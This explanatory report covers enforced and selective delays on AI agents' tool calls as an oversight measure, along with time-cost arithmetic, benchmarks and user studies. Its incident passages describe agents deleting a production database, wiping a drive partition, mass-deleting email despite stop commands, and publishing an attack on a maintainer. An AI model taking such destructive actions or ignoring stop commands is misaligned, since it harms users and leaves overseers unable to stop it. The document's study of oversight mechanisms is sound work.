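# What Enforced Delays on AI Agents Cost, and Whether Delaying Only Risky Actions Is Enough

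## What it means to slow an agent, and what can be lost

An enforced delay makes an AI agent wait before an action takes effect, so that someone has time to notice a mistake and cancel the action. Agents are AI systems that do things as well as answer questions. They edit files, run programs, fill in web forms and send messages, often faster than a person can follow. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that people find it hard to oversee a system that acts at superhuman speed, and that oversight can undermine the reason for using an agent, which is that it works alone. A delay is one of the simplest responses, but it slows the agent down. Delaying only the actions that could do real damage would lose less time, because the rest could run at full speed.

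### An agent, a tool call and a place to wait

Definitions of an agent vary. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines one as an AI system that takes in information from its environment, reasons over it with some autonomy and acts toward goals that a user has set. The language model at the centre of such a system produces only text. To change anything outside the conversation, it has to issue a tool call, a structured request to open a file, run a command or send a message, which other software then carries out. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) calls this software the harness. The harness connects the model to its tools, sets its permissions and executes its requests. An enforced delay therefore belongs in the harness, since the model must not be able to waive it.

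Suppose a freelance designer asks an agent to find the March invoice for a client, correct the hourly rate and email the new version. The agent might make seven tool calls: search the document folder, open the invoice, look up the agreed rate in the contract, write the new figure into the file, export a PDF, create an email draft with the PDF attached, and send it. The harness could delay any of these calls. Delaying the search doesn't prevent any harm, because searching doesn't change anything. Delaying the edit helps a little, but saving an earlier version of the file would help as much. Delaying the send is more useful, because if the agent has picked the wrong client or rate, this is the last chance to fix the mistake before someone else sees it.

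Other mechanisms also make an agent wait, and they differ mostly in what happens when nobody reacts.

| Mechanism | What starts the wait | What ends it | If nobody reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced delay | A tool call | The clock, or a cancellation | The action goes ahead |
| Grace period with a cancel button | A tool call, with a visible countdown | The clock, or the button | The action goes ahead |
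| Rate limit | Too many requests in a set period | The start of a new period | Later requests fail or wait their turn |
| Approval prompt | A tool call | A person's answer | The action does not happen |

A grace period is an enforced delay that the user can see, like the few seconds in which some mail programs let people take back a message. A rate limit restricts how much an agent can do in a given time. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists the caps that the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI place on their customers, counted in requests or tokens (fragments of text) per minute or per day. Such a cap would restrain an agent that tried to send 5,000 invoices in a minute, but it wouldn't stop one from sending a single invoice to the wrong client.

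A delay and an approval prompt differ in what happens when nobody responds: the action goes ahead after a delay, but an approval prompt keeps blocking it. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025), which covers software where people and programs share the work, likewise separates a delay of fixed length from one that lasts until another party acknowledges the action. *Right to History* (2026) describes a hybrid in which only actions that match certain rules wait, and the agent may go on with others. A timer can run, but when it expires the system treats silence as a rejection. If a designer is at lunch when the time runs out, an invoice stays unsent under that rule, whereas it would go out under an enforced delay.

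### What a delay buys and what it can cost

A delay gives people time to notice a mistake and cancel it. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that people lack this time. They coded 695 publicly documented incidents by what went wrong between the AI system and the people around it. In 60 of them, the failure was visible but nobody had a meaningful chance to stop it, and 54 of those 60 involved systems working with high autonomy. In the starkest case, a coding agent on a routine job deleted the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS in about nine seconds. A one-minute hold before the deletion would have given anyone watching time to step in.

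Wang and colleagues also count 152 incidents in which an error went unnoticed before it affected later actions or other people. A delay does not help in such cases unless something draws attention to the held action. In 42 incidents, people tried to stop the system or hand the matter to a human, and failed (an incident can fall into more than one category). In one of these, a director of alignment research at Meta watched an agent mass-delete her email. Stop commands from her phone had no effect, and she had to reach her computer and kill the process. Even if the harness had held each deletion for a minute, she would still have needed a working cancel button. All these counts come from incidents reported in two public databases, so they can't show how often agents fail in general.

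The most obvious loss is time. Every hold lengthens the task unless the agent has something else to do, and these waits add up over many tool calls (the next section includes the calculations). Throughput, the number of tasks an agent finishes in an hour, doesn't necessarily fall by the same proportion. A blocking hold stops the agent until the wait is over, while a non-blocking hold lets it continue with work that doesn't depend on the held action. With a non-blocking hold, a single task may therefore finish later while throughput barely changes.

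Users may also lose patience and either leave or turn the safeguard off. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) predicts that in security software, a rule requiring a person's approval for every urgent defensive step "would in practice be removed". This argument is about approval prompts and includes no measurements, but the same reasoning applies to delays, which give no protection once a user has switched them off.

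Finally, an action can arrive too late to be useful. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) gives an example from a colour-matching game. The agent chose the cyan swatch but took 5.8 seconds to produce the click, and in that time the swatches rotated. A monitoring program discarded the click, which would have landed on orange. The model itself caused this delay, and an enforced delay would add to it. The stakes are higher in the security cases that *Builder, Defender, Breaker* considers, such as isolating a computer that would keep leaking data during the wait. It proposes that an accountable person authorise in advance a class of actions that the machine may take at once, all of them reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate.

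There is one report of a user deliberately slowing down a real agent. Some web-browsing agents let users set the interval between steps, which in effect is an adjustable delay on every action. An interviewee in *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (2025) lengthened this interval, hoping for more precise work, and found that performance got worse. Pages that changed during the pause might explain this, but nobody checked, and the report is one person's impression.

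### Attended and unattended use

How much a delay matters depends on whether the user is waiting for the agent. In attended use, a person watches the agent work, while in unattended use they hand over the task and return later. *Slow AI* (Nielsen, 2025), an essay by a veteran usability researcher, puts the limit for a back-and-forth exchange with a computer at about ten seconds per turn, and preferably under one. Agents that run for half an hour or overnight far exceed that limit. Their users switch to other work, and when they return they have to reconstruct what they asked for and why.

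A 20-second hold is therefore a serious interruption for someone who is watching the screen, but barely matters in a two-hour run that nobody is watching. It also protects least in the unwatched run, because it ends before the user sees it and can cancel. For unattended use, the system's designer has to add a much longer hold, a notification that reaches the user, or an automatic check, or else replace the delay with an approval prompt. Nielsen leans toward the prompt, but only for some actions. In his scheme, the agent starts work without waiting for the user to approve its plan, at the risk of redoing some steps, but waits for approval before taking destructive actions that nobody can undo.

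Real use falls between the two extremes. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) finds four patterns among people working with browsing agents, from hands-off users to users who take over, and notes that some stop the agent early to avoid a mistake they could not recover from. Watching an agent is also tiring. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) observed eight people using commercial agents, and six said they were still unsure when to look, even though they could take control. One participant would rather do the whole job by hand than check each of the agent's steps. A hold with a notification could at least show such a user when to look, if notifications are rare.

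### Which actions to hold

A uniform delay adds the same wait to every tool call. A selective delay adds a wait only to actions that the system classes as risky, usually because they are irreversible, costly or externally visible. These three properties often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

- Irreversible: nobody can restore the earlier state with the means at hand. An agent empties a folder of old scratch notes that has no backup. The notes were worth nothing and no outsider ever saw them, but they are gone.
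- Costly: the action takes a lot of money or labour, either to carry out or to put right. An agent reformats 40,000 records in an internal database that has a full backup. Everything can come back, at the price of an engineer's day.
- Externally visible: people or systems outside the agent's workspace can see the effect or act on it. An agent sets the user's status to "away" in the office chat. One click restores it, for free, but colleagues may already have stopped calling.

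The scratch notes also show a weakness of the scheme, since a strict rule on irreversibility would delay many trivial deletions. Recorded incidents tend to meet several of the grounds for delay at once. In Wang and colleagues' collection, an agent asked to clear one project's cache wiped a whole drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Another, asked to find cheap eggs, bought a dozen for about $31. A third published an attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code.

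Irreversibility also comes in degrees. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into those that change nothing, those that can be exactly undone, those that can only be compensated for, and those that can't be undone or compensated for. The invoice task can involve all four. Opening the file changes nothing, and an edit can be exactly undone if the old version survives. A correction and an apology can compensate for an email with the wrong rate. But if the attachment contained another client's confidential prices, the agent couldn't compensate for the disclosure, because it couldn't make the recipient forget them.

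Guidance on human review makes much the same distinction. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends automated policy for low-risk, reversible actions and human review for actions that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence. Shi and DiFranzo argue that requiring approval for every click defeats the purpose of delegating, while a checkpoint after a payment or a delivered message "records consent too late". Builders seldom say publicly where they place checkpoints. Only six of the 63 papers and documents about agents that Shi and DiFranzo examined made this clear, though one person classified them all, and a product may have controls that its documentation leaves out.

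Unlike a uniform delay, any selective scheme has to sort risky actions from harmless ones. It will hold some harmless actions (false positives) and let some harmful ones through (false negatives). How often each error occurs has to be measured, and a later section covers this.

Some developers already make their agents wait only before certain actions. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers of agent products at IBM for about an hour each. Seven had limited their agents' autonomy by making users confirm, approve or revise what the agent was about to do, which the researchers call especially vital in high-stakes operations. One developer's agent asked for confirmation before actions such as "run the delete policy function". Another let users revise the agent's plan when they were unhappy with it, so not all seven reserved user intervention for dangerous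 steps. Some developers tried to avoid the issue by designing every action so that the user could undo it, but two interviewees acknowledged that this is not always possible.

The same interviews show why developers hesitate to add more. Twelve of the 35 described a trade-off between reducing risk and keeping the agent useful, and 22 mentioned engineering costs. Four worried about compounding latency, because each extra tool or layer can add to the response time. An enforced delay would increase it further. Lee and colleagues recruited only people who had already dealt with agent risks, at one company, and relied on their accounts of their own work. The confirmations were approval prompts, not delays that expire. The study does establish that product teams already sort actions by their stakes, but it has no figures on how much harm the confirmations prevented.

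### The missing trial

A randomized trial would answer the question directly. Participants would use a tool-using agent with no delay, a uniform delay or a selective delay, and some of their tasks would contain planted mistakes. To measure the drawbacks of delay, the experimenters would record task time, the number of tasks completed, user satisfaction and whether users switched the delay off. To measure the benefit, they would count how many planted mistakes someone cancelled in time. A search of the literature found no such trial.

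Several studies come near the missing trial, and *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) has the closest design. At each eligible tool call, the software randomly assigns the call, with equal probability, to go through a review or run directly, and the task's outcome is scored at the end. In a simulated shop, review improved the success rate for several kinds of order handling. In a second test environment, the effect varied with the agent and the capability under test. To become the missing trial, this design would need a wait in place of the review, and a person who has to sit through the wait and may or may not use it.

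In Zhou and colleagues' main experiment, 48 participants supervised simulated agents that made mistakes, once with a check only at the end and once with checks along the way. Thirty-nine preferred the intermediate checks, and tasks took 13.54% less time with them. Stopping an agent can therefore save time, because catching a mistake early can avoid a long redo. But these agents waited for a person's answer, whereas a delay ends after a set time even if nobody responds, and the mistakes (a missing shopping item, a badly edited image, a wrong ingredient in a cooking game) could be fixed with a second attempt. Experiments that impose real waiting times, such as *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), have delayed a chatbot's replies, so there was no action to cancel.

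*Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) proposes a comparison close to the missing one. It would compare pauses before consequential decisions with continuous monitoring and with review after the fact, measuring what developers catch and how much effort, time and rework each approach requires of them. So far this is a research plan. Until someone runs such a trial, the figures for what is lost through delays and the figures for what delays prevent come from different studies of different systems, so comparing them takes some inference.

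## The arithmetic of delays on every action and on some

Calculating the time lost to a delay does not require a trial. The loss depends on how many tool calls the agent makes, how long each one lasts, how many the harness holds, and how long it holds them.

### How long one run takes

A run is one task from start to finish. Suppose an agent makes N tool calls in a run, and each takes c seconds on average, including the time the model spends choosing it. With no delay, the run lasts Nc seconds. Now suppose the harness holds a share p of the calls for d seconds each, and every hold is blocking. That makes pN holds, which together add pNd seconds. The run now lasts

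N(c + pd) seconds.

Under a uniform delay, p is 1. A selective delay leaves everything else in the formula alone and makes p smaller.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) puts multistep sessions at dozens to hundreds of tool calls, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) puts a single action at roughly 100 milliseconds to several seconds. A run of 200 calls at 3 seconds each is therefore long but plausible. The table shows how a 30-second hold affects that run and the same run with 1-second calls. The 1% and 20% shares are illustrative, and a later section covers measured shares.

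| Share of calls held | Holds per run | Run time, 3-second calls | Compared with no delay | Run time, 1-second calls | Compared with no delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 600 s | 1× | 200 s | 1× |
| 1% | 2 | 660 s | 1.1× | 260 s | 1.3× |
| 20% | 40 | 1,800 s | 3× | 1,400 s | 7× |
| All | 200 | 6,600 s | 11× | 6,200 s | 31× |

With 3-second calls, the uniform delay stretches a ten-minute job to almost two hours, while holding only two calls adds a minute. But even a selective delay triples the run time if it holds one call in five. Dividing the formula by Nc gives a slowdown of 1 + pd/c, so the run time doubles when p reaches c/d, which is 10% in this example. A sorting rule that often holds harmless actions can quickly reach that level.

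The formula also shows that an operator can trade the number of holds against their length. The uniform delay adds 6,000 seconds to the run. For the same total, the harness could instead hold only the two riskiest calls for 50 minutes each, which is long enough for a notification to reach someone who has left the desk.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) warns against simply adding up the phases that come before an authorized action, because they can overlap. If the agent can do other work during a hold, the formula overstates the loss; a later section covers this case. Cancelling an action also changes the total because the wait ends early, but the agent may have to redo some work.

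Holds add a lot of time because people are slow, and software can check an action much faster. In *Before the Tool Call* (2026), an automated authorization check took a median of 53 milliseconds on the server, excluding network time. Over 200 calls that adds up to about 11 seconds, compared with 6,000 seconds for the uniform hold. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats even checks of tens to hundreds of milliseconds per call as a possible bottleneck, and a hold long enough for a person to read and react takes at least a hundred times longer.

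### Faster agents lose proportionally more

The right-hand side of the table shows faster agents, whose run takes 200 seconds without delays instead of 600. The uniform delay still adds 6,000 seconds, so the slowdown grows from 11 times to 31 times. An operator who buys a faster model gets almost none of the benefit, because the run still takes well over an hour and a half.

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) found a similar effect in a simulation of mandatory authorization delays. The agent is a simple search program with no language model. It looks for useful ideas in a pool where nine in ten are worthless. Testing an idea takes one unit of time, and some ideas become available only after the agent has confirmed others. In the version with delays, Luuk chose ten ideas that many others depend on and required authorization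 to test them, which raised the testing time to 20 units each.

An efficient agent, which picks the best available idea nine times out of ten, needed 10.5 units on average to make all the progress open to it without gates. With gates it needed 51.5, or 4.9 times as long. An ordinary agent, which picks the best idea one time in ten and otherwise chooses at random, went from 90.3 units to 146, or 1.6 times as long. The gates added more time to the ordinary agent's run, about 56 units against 41, so the efficient agent's slowdown is proportionally larger only because its run was so short without them. Waits make up more of the run both for this agent, which is fast because it takes fewer steps, and for the agent in the table, which is fast because each step is shorter.

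The slowdown also depends on how long the wait is relative to an ordinary step. In another scenario, each test took 100 units and a gate multiplied that time by five instead of 20. The efficient agent then took only 1.9 times as long with gates as without.

Luuk welcomes the disproportionate slowdown as a way to restrain very capable systems, but it is a drawback for someone who wants an agent to finish a job. The simulation can't show whether any benefit outweighs that drawback, because it models only time, not the mistakes someone might catch during the wait. Luuk also offers the simulation as an illustration of a theory, not as a model of agents in use.

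### Running more agents at once

An operator with many tasks may care less about how long each one takes than about how many finish in an hour. Little's law, a theorem from queueing theory, connects the two. Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, describe it as relating the average wait in a system to the average number of items there, through the average rate of arrivals. If runs finish as fast as new ones start, this becomes

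runs in progress = completion rate × time per run.

The law does not require runs to be similar in length or to start at regular intervals. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* points out that it also holds exactly over a finite period, so an operator can apply it to an afternoon's log as well as to a long-run average.

Suppose an operator keeps ten agents busy with the 200-call task. At ten minutes per run, the agents finish 60 runs an hour. The next table shows how a 30-second blocking hold changes that rate, and how many agents the operator would need to get back to 60.

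| Share of calls held | Runs per hour with 10 agents | Agents needed for 60 runs per hour | Actions on hold at any moment, at 60 runs per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| 1% | 55 | 11 | 1 |
| 20% | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| All | 5.5 | 110 | 100 |

More parallel runs can therefore make up for even a uniform delay. At any moment, ten of the 110 agents are working and 100 are waiting. The waiting agents need not cost much, since they make no extra calls to the model and the main expense is keeping their workspaces open. If a paused workspace cost 5 cents an hour (an invented figure), the 100 extra workspaces would add about 8 cents to each finished run.

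The other drawbacks are harder to avoid. The operator needs 110 independent tasks, and a designer with one invoice to correct doesn't have that many. Agents working on the same files may overwrite each other's changes. Each customer still waits an hour and 50 minutes, because parallel work raises throughput without shortening any single run. Luuk makes the same point about parallel experiments, and adds that running many at once takes more permissions and resources.

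Supervision is likely to break down first. At 60 runs an hour, a uniform delay creates 12,000 holds an hour, more than three every second. No person can read that many, so restoring throughput this way removes most of the protection the delay was supposed to provide. If only 1% of calls were held, a supervisor would see a new hold every 30 seconds, which is demanding but possible for a while.

A rate limit behaves differently. Suppose the operator's whole account may make 2,000 tool calls an hour. At 200 calls per run, at most ten runs can finish in that hour. With ten agents, each run takes an hour. With 110 agents, each run takes 11 hours, and the operator still gets ten results an hour. Little's law explains the difference. A delay fixes the time per run, so adding runs raises the completion rate. A rate limit fixes the completion rate, so adding runs only makes each of them slower. (If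 the limit applied to each agent separately, extra agents would get around it.)

This makes the two mechanisms useful against different dangers. Unlike a rate limit, a delay gives someone a chance to stop a single wrong action, but it doesn't cap the total number of actions. The 110 delayed agents carry out as many actions an hour as the ten undelayed ones did.

### When a hold pays for itself

Whether a hold is worthwhile depends on what it saves as well as what it costs. Imagine 1,000 actions that each wait a minute, and suppose a minute's wait costs $1. The waits cost $1,000 in total. If 0.5% of the actions are wrong, that makes five mistakes. If someone notices and cancels a mistake during the hold 20% of the time, the holds stop one of the five. Stopping that one mistake has to save more than $1,000, or the operator would have done better without the holds. For a single action, the rule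 is that a hold pays when

chance the action is wrong × chance the hold gets it stopped × loss avoided > cost of waiting.

With these numbers, 0.005 × 0.2 × the loss must exceed $1, so the loss must exceed $1,000. This expected-value calculation uses illustrative figures. A search of the literature found no study that estimates all four quantities for a real agent.

The loss avoided is what the mistake would cost even with the best available repair, so it depends heavily on whether the action can be reversed. If a user can restore an earlier version of a file in less than a minute, a wrong edit costs less than $1 to fix. A one-minute hold on that edit costs more than the repair, so it is never worthwhile, even if the agent is certain to be wrong and the user is certain to notice.

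The rule favours selective delay when most of the possible damage comes from a few actions. Suppose that in the same 200-call run, with one-minute holds and the same chances as before, a mistake in either of two calls would cost $5,000, while a mistake in any of the other 198 would cost $20.

- Holding the two risky calls costs $2 and saves $10 on average.
- Holding the other 198 costs $198 and saves about $4.

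A uniform delay therefore costs $200 and saves about $14. The selective delay gets 72% of that saving for 1% of the cost, so it is the only one that saves more than it costs. This depends on the harness recognising both risky calls. If it misses one, the selective saving drops to $5.

The chance of stopping a mistake also varies. If a supervisor faces a hundred holds at once and the catch rate falls from 20% to 2%, a hold is worthwhile only when it protects against a loss of more than $10,000. If nobody is watching, no loss is large enough to justify the wait. But waiting also costs less when nobody is sitting there. If a minute of an idle agent's time costs one cent, and a notification keeps the catch rate at 20%, a hold is worthwhile once the possible loss exceeds $10. This lower cost can justify holds on many more actions, provided the notifications still get someone's attention.

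Any rule applied to one action at a time handles small errors poorly. In the example, mistakes in the 198 minor calls cause an average loss of almost $20 per run, compared with $50 from the two risky calls. Delaying only the risky calls therefore does nothing about more than a quarter of the expected damage. Delaying the minor calls too would cost $198 and recover only about $4 of that loss. Checking the finished work would probably do better, as long as the errors can still be fixed by then.

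An agent can also repeat a mistake. Suppose it misreads a discount rule and undercharges 4,000 customers by $3 each, for a total loss of $12,000. Holding any one of those orders saves a fraction of a cent on average, which is less than the wait costs, so the harness would let each order through. If the harness instead treated the batch as one action and held it once, before the first order, the wait would cost $1 and save $12 on average. The harness therefore has to keep count of what an agent has done, as well as assess the next call.

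### When a late action is a worse action

So far, the rule has included only time as a drawback of waiting. It also has to include any value that an action loses by arriving late.

When a task has a deadline, a delay does no harm if it fits into the spare time, but a longer one can make the result worthless. Suppose the 200-call run starts at 5 p.m. and someone needs the result at 6. With no delay, it finishes at 5:10. Holding 20% of calls for 30 seconds each moves the finish to 5:30, which is just as good. Holding every call for 30 seconds moves it to 6:50, when nobody needs the result any more. The effect of the same delay can therefore vary from day to day, depending on how much spare time there is.

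In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) measured how agents cope with time-sensitive tasks in a simulated smartphone. In one task, the agent has to message colleagues about who will order a cab, and order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. The simulated clock keeps running while the model composes its next step. Under these conditions, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 8.1% of the time-sensitive tasks, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting completed none. When the researchers stopped counting the models' response time, Claude's score rose to 26.7% and GPT-5's to 34.4%. Only the timing had changed, so the comparison isolates the effect of slow responses well. However, the models date from 2025, and they failed most of the tasks even when their response time didn't count.

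In other tasks, the correct decision keeps changing. Lin and Wang (2026), in *StreamDecisionBench*, give the example of software that must pause a call recorder while a customer reads out card details. They show that the damage from lateness grows with both the delay and the rate of change. If each decision takes effect L seconds late, and a period of H seconds divides into K stretches, each longer than L and with its own correct decision, then an outdated decision is in force for a share KL/H of the time. If the correct setting changes once a minute, a 30-second hold on every change leaves the wrong setting in place half the time.

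Lin and Wang tested models on synthetic streams of events from software debugging, factory assembly, support calls and presentations. OpenAI's Astra, at its low reasoning setting, chose correctly 99.9% of the time when timing didn't count, but its score fell to 49.5% when it did. Jev, a commercial model built for fast decisions, responded in 0.23 seconds. It scored 62.4% when timing didn't count and 58.5% when it did, the latter 9 points higher than Astra's score. Astra's delay came from its own thinking, which improved its answers. An enforced delay of the same length would make an answer equally late but wouldn't improve it unless someone used the time to correct it.

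Prices can become outdated even faster. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), language models traded Nvidia and Amazon shares in a simulation based on one day's data. A model with 14 billion parameters took 1,302 milliseconds to respond and earned 17.20%. A compressed version of the same model took 801 milliseconds and earned 23.14%. Responding half a second sooner therefore earned an extra $594 on the starting capital of $10,000. Smaller models responded faster still but lost money because they made worse decisions.

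These yields don't show what a real trader would lose by waiting, because Kang and colleagues built the penalty into their simulated exchange, which gives faster agents better prices on a linear scale. In their *Street Fighter* experiments, responding faster than about 200 milliseconds brought no further benefit because each move takes that long to complete. Waiting becomes a serious disadvantage only when it is long compared with the pace of the task, and a 30-second hold would be very long for either trading or fighting games.

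A late action can also do harm. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, tested agents in games that keep running while the agent decides. In a game of Snake, a left turn was safe when the model observed the board, but the model took 824 milliseconds to respond, and by then the snake had moved and the turn was fatal. Pan and colleagues distinguish the time a model takes to respond from the "action age", which runs from the observation until the action takes effect. An enforced delay adds to the action age even if the model responds instantly. A person who reviews a held action may therefore approve it because it looks sensible, although the situation has since changed.

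When these games paused for each decision, GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, beat the much faster Jev in five of six types of game. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.51 points out of 100, against 13.51 for Jev. *ROAR* (2026) used multiplayer shooting games and found that every model's average performance also fell under real-time conditions, most of all in the cooperative level. Agents there have to coordinate with teammates as the game continues, so delaying one agent could also hurt its teammates' performance.

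Agents may get better at coping with delay. According to *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026), they perform poorly under time pressure because developers train them in environments that wait for them to act. The paper suggests that training against a running clock could help. Another approach is to do the slow thinking in advance. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games and write instructions for it, which raised Jev's average from 13.51 to 24.19. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* likewise proposes authorising security actions in advance. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) instead runs quick and slow reasoning side by side, and reports larger gains as time limits tighten.

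A search found no measurements of what holds cost in incident response, but the rule gives a sense of the scale. Suppose a computer is leaking data at a cost of $500 a minute, and an agent wants to disconnect it. If the agent is right 99.5% of the time, a one-minute hold costs an average of about $498 in leaked data, plus $1 for the wait. If the hold has a 20% chance of stopping a mistake, it is worth its cost only if disconnecting the wrong computer would cost at least about half a million dollars. For most office computers, it would be better to disconnect at once and reconnect the machine later if the agent was wrong.

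Sorting actions by whether they are irreversible, costly or externally visible doesn't account for this urgency. A share purchase can meet all three criteria, so a selective scheme would hold it, even though it may lose value faster than almost anything else an agent does. The designer therefore also has to consider how quickly such actions lose value. If a hold is still worthwhile, the harness should recheck the facts when it ends and, for example, drop the purchase if the price has moved beyond the user's limit.

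## Laboratory experiments with delayed AI replies

An operator can calculate how many seconds a delay adds, but not how much the wait will bother people. Most experiments on this question use chatbots. Researchers delay a reply by a few seconds and then ask people what they thought of it. The results are mixed. In one experiment, people who waited longer thought better of the answers, while in another they thought worse of the system.

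### Limits from the days of terminals

Interface designers have long worked with three limits on response time. A response within about 0.1 seconds feels immediate, and Nielsen, who helped make these limits well known, writes on his site UX Tigers that users feel as if they, not the computer, caused the result. A response within about one second leaves the user's train of thought intact, and after about ten seconds attention drifts.

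Such limits go back to work on computer terminals. Miller (1968), a behavioural scientist at IBM, considered people who typed commands or pointed at a screen with a light pen. His paper, *Response time in man-computer conversational transactions*, listed 17 kinds of response and estimated a time limit for each. A key press should register within 0.1 seconds, and the computer should acknowledge a routine request within two seconds, but loading a program could take 15 seconds, or a minute at most. Miller called these figures "best calculated guesses" and wanted researchers to check them with practised users doing real work.

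Miller expected efficiency to fall in sudden drops as waits grew longer. Once someone's attention has moved elsewhere, a ten-second wait may be no better than a wait of one minute or five. He also argued that people tolerate a delay better when they have just finished a step. Someone who has found a number in the phone book minds an interruption less than someone still looking for it. By that reasoning, a designer watching an agent correct an invoice would mind a hold on the finished email less than a hold between finding the file and opening it. Selective delays would often fall near the end of a task, because sending or paying tends to complete a piece of work.

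In a 1984 review of experiments, Shneiderman found that frequent users preferred responses in under a second for most tasks and got more done as responses sped up, but made more errors when responses came too quickly or too slowly. The systems in these older studies mostly did something predictable, such as opening a file, so users could learn little about the quality of the result from the length of a pause. Nobody can predict exactly what a language model will write, so users have more room to read meaning into how long it takes.

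### Slower text seemed more thoughtful

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Felicia Tan and colleagues had 240 people work with GPT-4o, then the default model in the free version of ChatGPT, through a chat window like ChatGPT's. The software set the time to first token, the wait before any text appeared, at 2, 9 or 20 seconds. During the wait, participants saw a pulsing cursor but no message that the model was "thinking". The text then appeared at the same speed for everyone.

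The researchers randomly assigned each person one delay and one kind of task. About half did three creation tasks, such as writing a slogan for an online study platform. The others did three advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend who wanted to leave marketing and become an artist.

Waiting 20 seconds instead of 2 made no significant difference to how many prompts people sent or how often they copied, pasted or restarted conversations. The kind of task mattered more, with people sending an average of 6.20 prompts for the creation tasks and 5.14 for the advice tasks. The delay did change how thoughtful the answers seemed.

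| Time to first token | Noticed a delay (creation) | Noticed a delay (advice) | Thoughtfulness, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 29.3% | 23.7% | 5.76 |
| 9 seconds | 60.5% | 73.0% | 6.09 |
| 20 seconds | 80.0% | 82.9% | 6.11 |

People also rated the answers as more useful after 9 seconds (6.44) than after 2 (6.19), while usefulness ratings after 20 seconds didn't differ significantly from either. The delay had no significant effect on ratings of clarity, relevance, understanding, trust or whether the answers met expectations. It also had no significant effect on any measure in a standard workload questionnaire, and average frustration stayed between 10.3 and 16.9 out of 100.

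The 140 people who had noticed a delay then described how it affected them. Some comments fitted more than one theme.

- 45% said it made little or no difference.
- 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing.
- 14% said the wait was acceptable if the answer was good.
- 14% suspected a technical problem. One person wondered whether their internet connection had failed.
- 9% changed how they worked, for example by putting more into each prompt. Seven of these 12 people had the 20-second delay.
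- 7% found it frustrating, worrying or distracting.
- 4% used the time to plan or reread. All five had the 9-second delay.

In NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better*, Tan says that a short pause "can signal care and deliberation". The comments fit that explanation, but the effect is small. Thoughtfulness ratings differed by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, and delay accounted for less than 4% of the variation in them. Testing seven ratings also makes it more likely that at least one would differ by chance. After a strict correction for this, the thoughtfulness result would be borderline statistically significant and the usefulness result would fall well short of significance.

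The choice of participants adds some doubt. Tan and colleagues had usable records for 309 people but excluded 63 whose typical wait exceeded the assigned delay by more than 20%. This kept the three delays distinct, but it allowed only 0.4 seconds of extra waiting at the shortest delay and four seconds at the longest, so it may have removed different kinds of people from each group. The remaining participants were adults in the United States who already used AI assistants at least once a month. They received $4 for a session that typically took 25 minutes, and no deadline or customer depended on their work. Anyone who gave up on the chatbot because it was slow would have had to abandon the session.

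### Slower speech seemed less competent

Waiting had the opposite effect in a study of spoken conversation. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had 54 university participants talk in virtual reality with nine computer-generated characters, including a shop clerk, a hotel receptionist and a museum volunteer. A language model wrote the characters' replies during the conversation. These "agents" were virtual people who talked but didn't carry out tool calls on a user's behalf.

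The characters began to answer after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. The shortest delay was the time the system needed to respond. During the wait, a character stood idle, displayed a spinning icon with a processing sound, or made a thinking gesture and said something like "Hmm, let's see..." Each participant experienced all nine combinations of delay and behaviour.

When the characters stood idle, participants found them less engaging and less competent with a 6.5-second delay than with a 1.5-second delay. They also felt more uncomfortable, had a worse impression of the character and were less willing to interact with it again. At 4 seconds, participants noticed that the reply was slower, but none of those other ratings differed significantly from the ratings at 1.5 seconds. Maslych and colleagues recommend keeping delays below 4 seconds. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, although three delay lengths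 are too few to establish a precise limit.

Consistent with these ratings, 33 of the 54 participants said at the end of the session that the character they liked least was one that had taken 6.5 seconds to reply. About 18 would have done so by chance.

The gesture and filler phrase made the 4-second and 6.5-second replies seem faster, but didn't significantly improve engagement, competence or any of the other ratings. The icon and sound didn't significantly improve any rating. But when participants ranked the options for future systems, 35 put the filler phrases and gestures first, 12 preferred the icon and sound, and seven preferred neither. Fillers may therefore make people more willing to accept a slow system without improving their opinion of it.

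Several differences between the two experiments could explain why their results differ. Speech has stricter timing than text, and Miller noted that silences of more than four seconds become embarrassing in conversation because they suggest that the exchange has broken down. The participants in virtual reality also met fast and slow characters in the same session, so they could compare them directly, whereas each of Tan's participants experienced only one speed. Finally, Tan's questions were about the answers, while most of the questions in virtual reality were about the character and the experience of talking to it, and a person can find an answer thoughtful but dislike waiting for it.

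### Visible effort

People sometimes value a slow service, and a well-known explanation is the "labor illusion," the tendency to value a service more when you can see it working for you. Buell and Norton (2011) introduced the term in *The Labor Illusion*, which reports experiments with simulated travel and dating websites.

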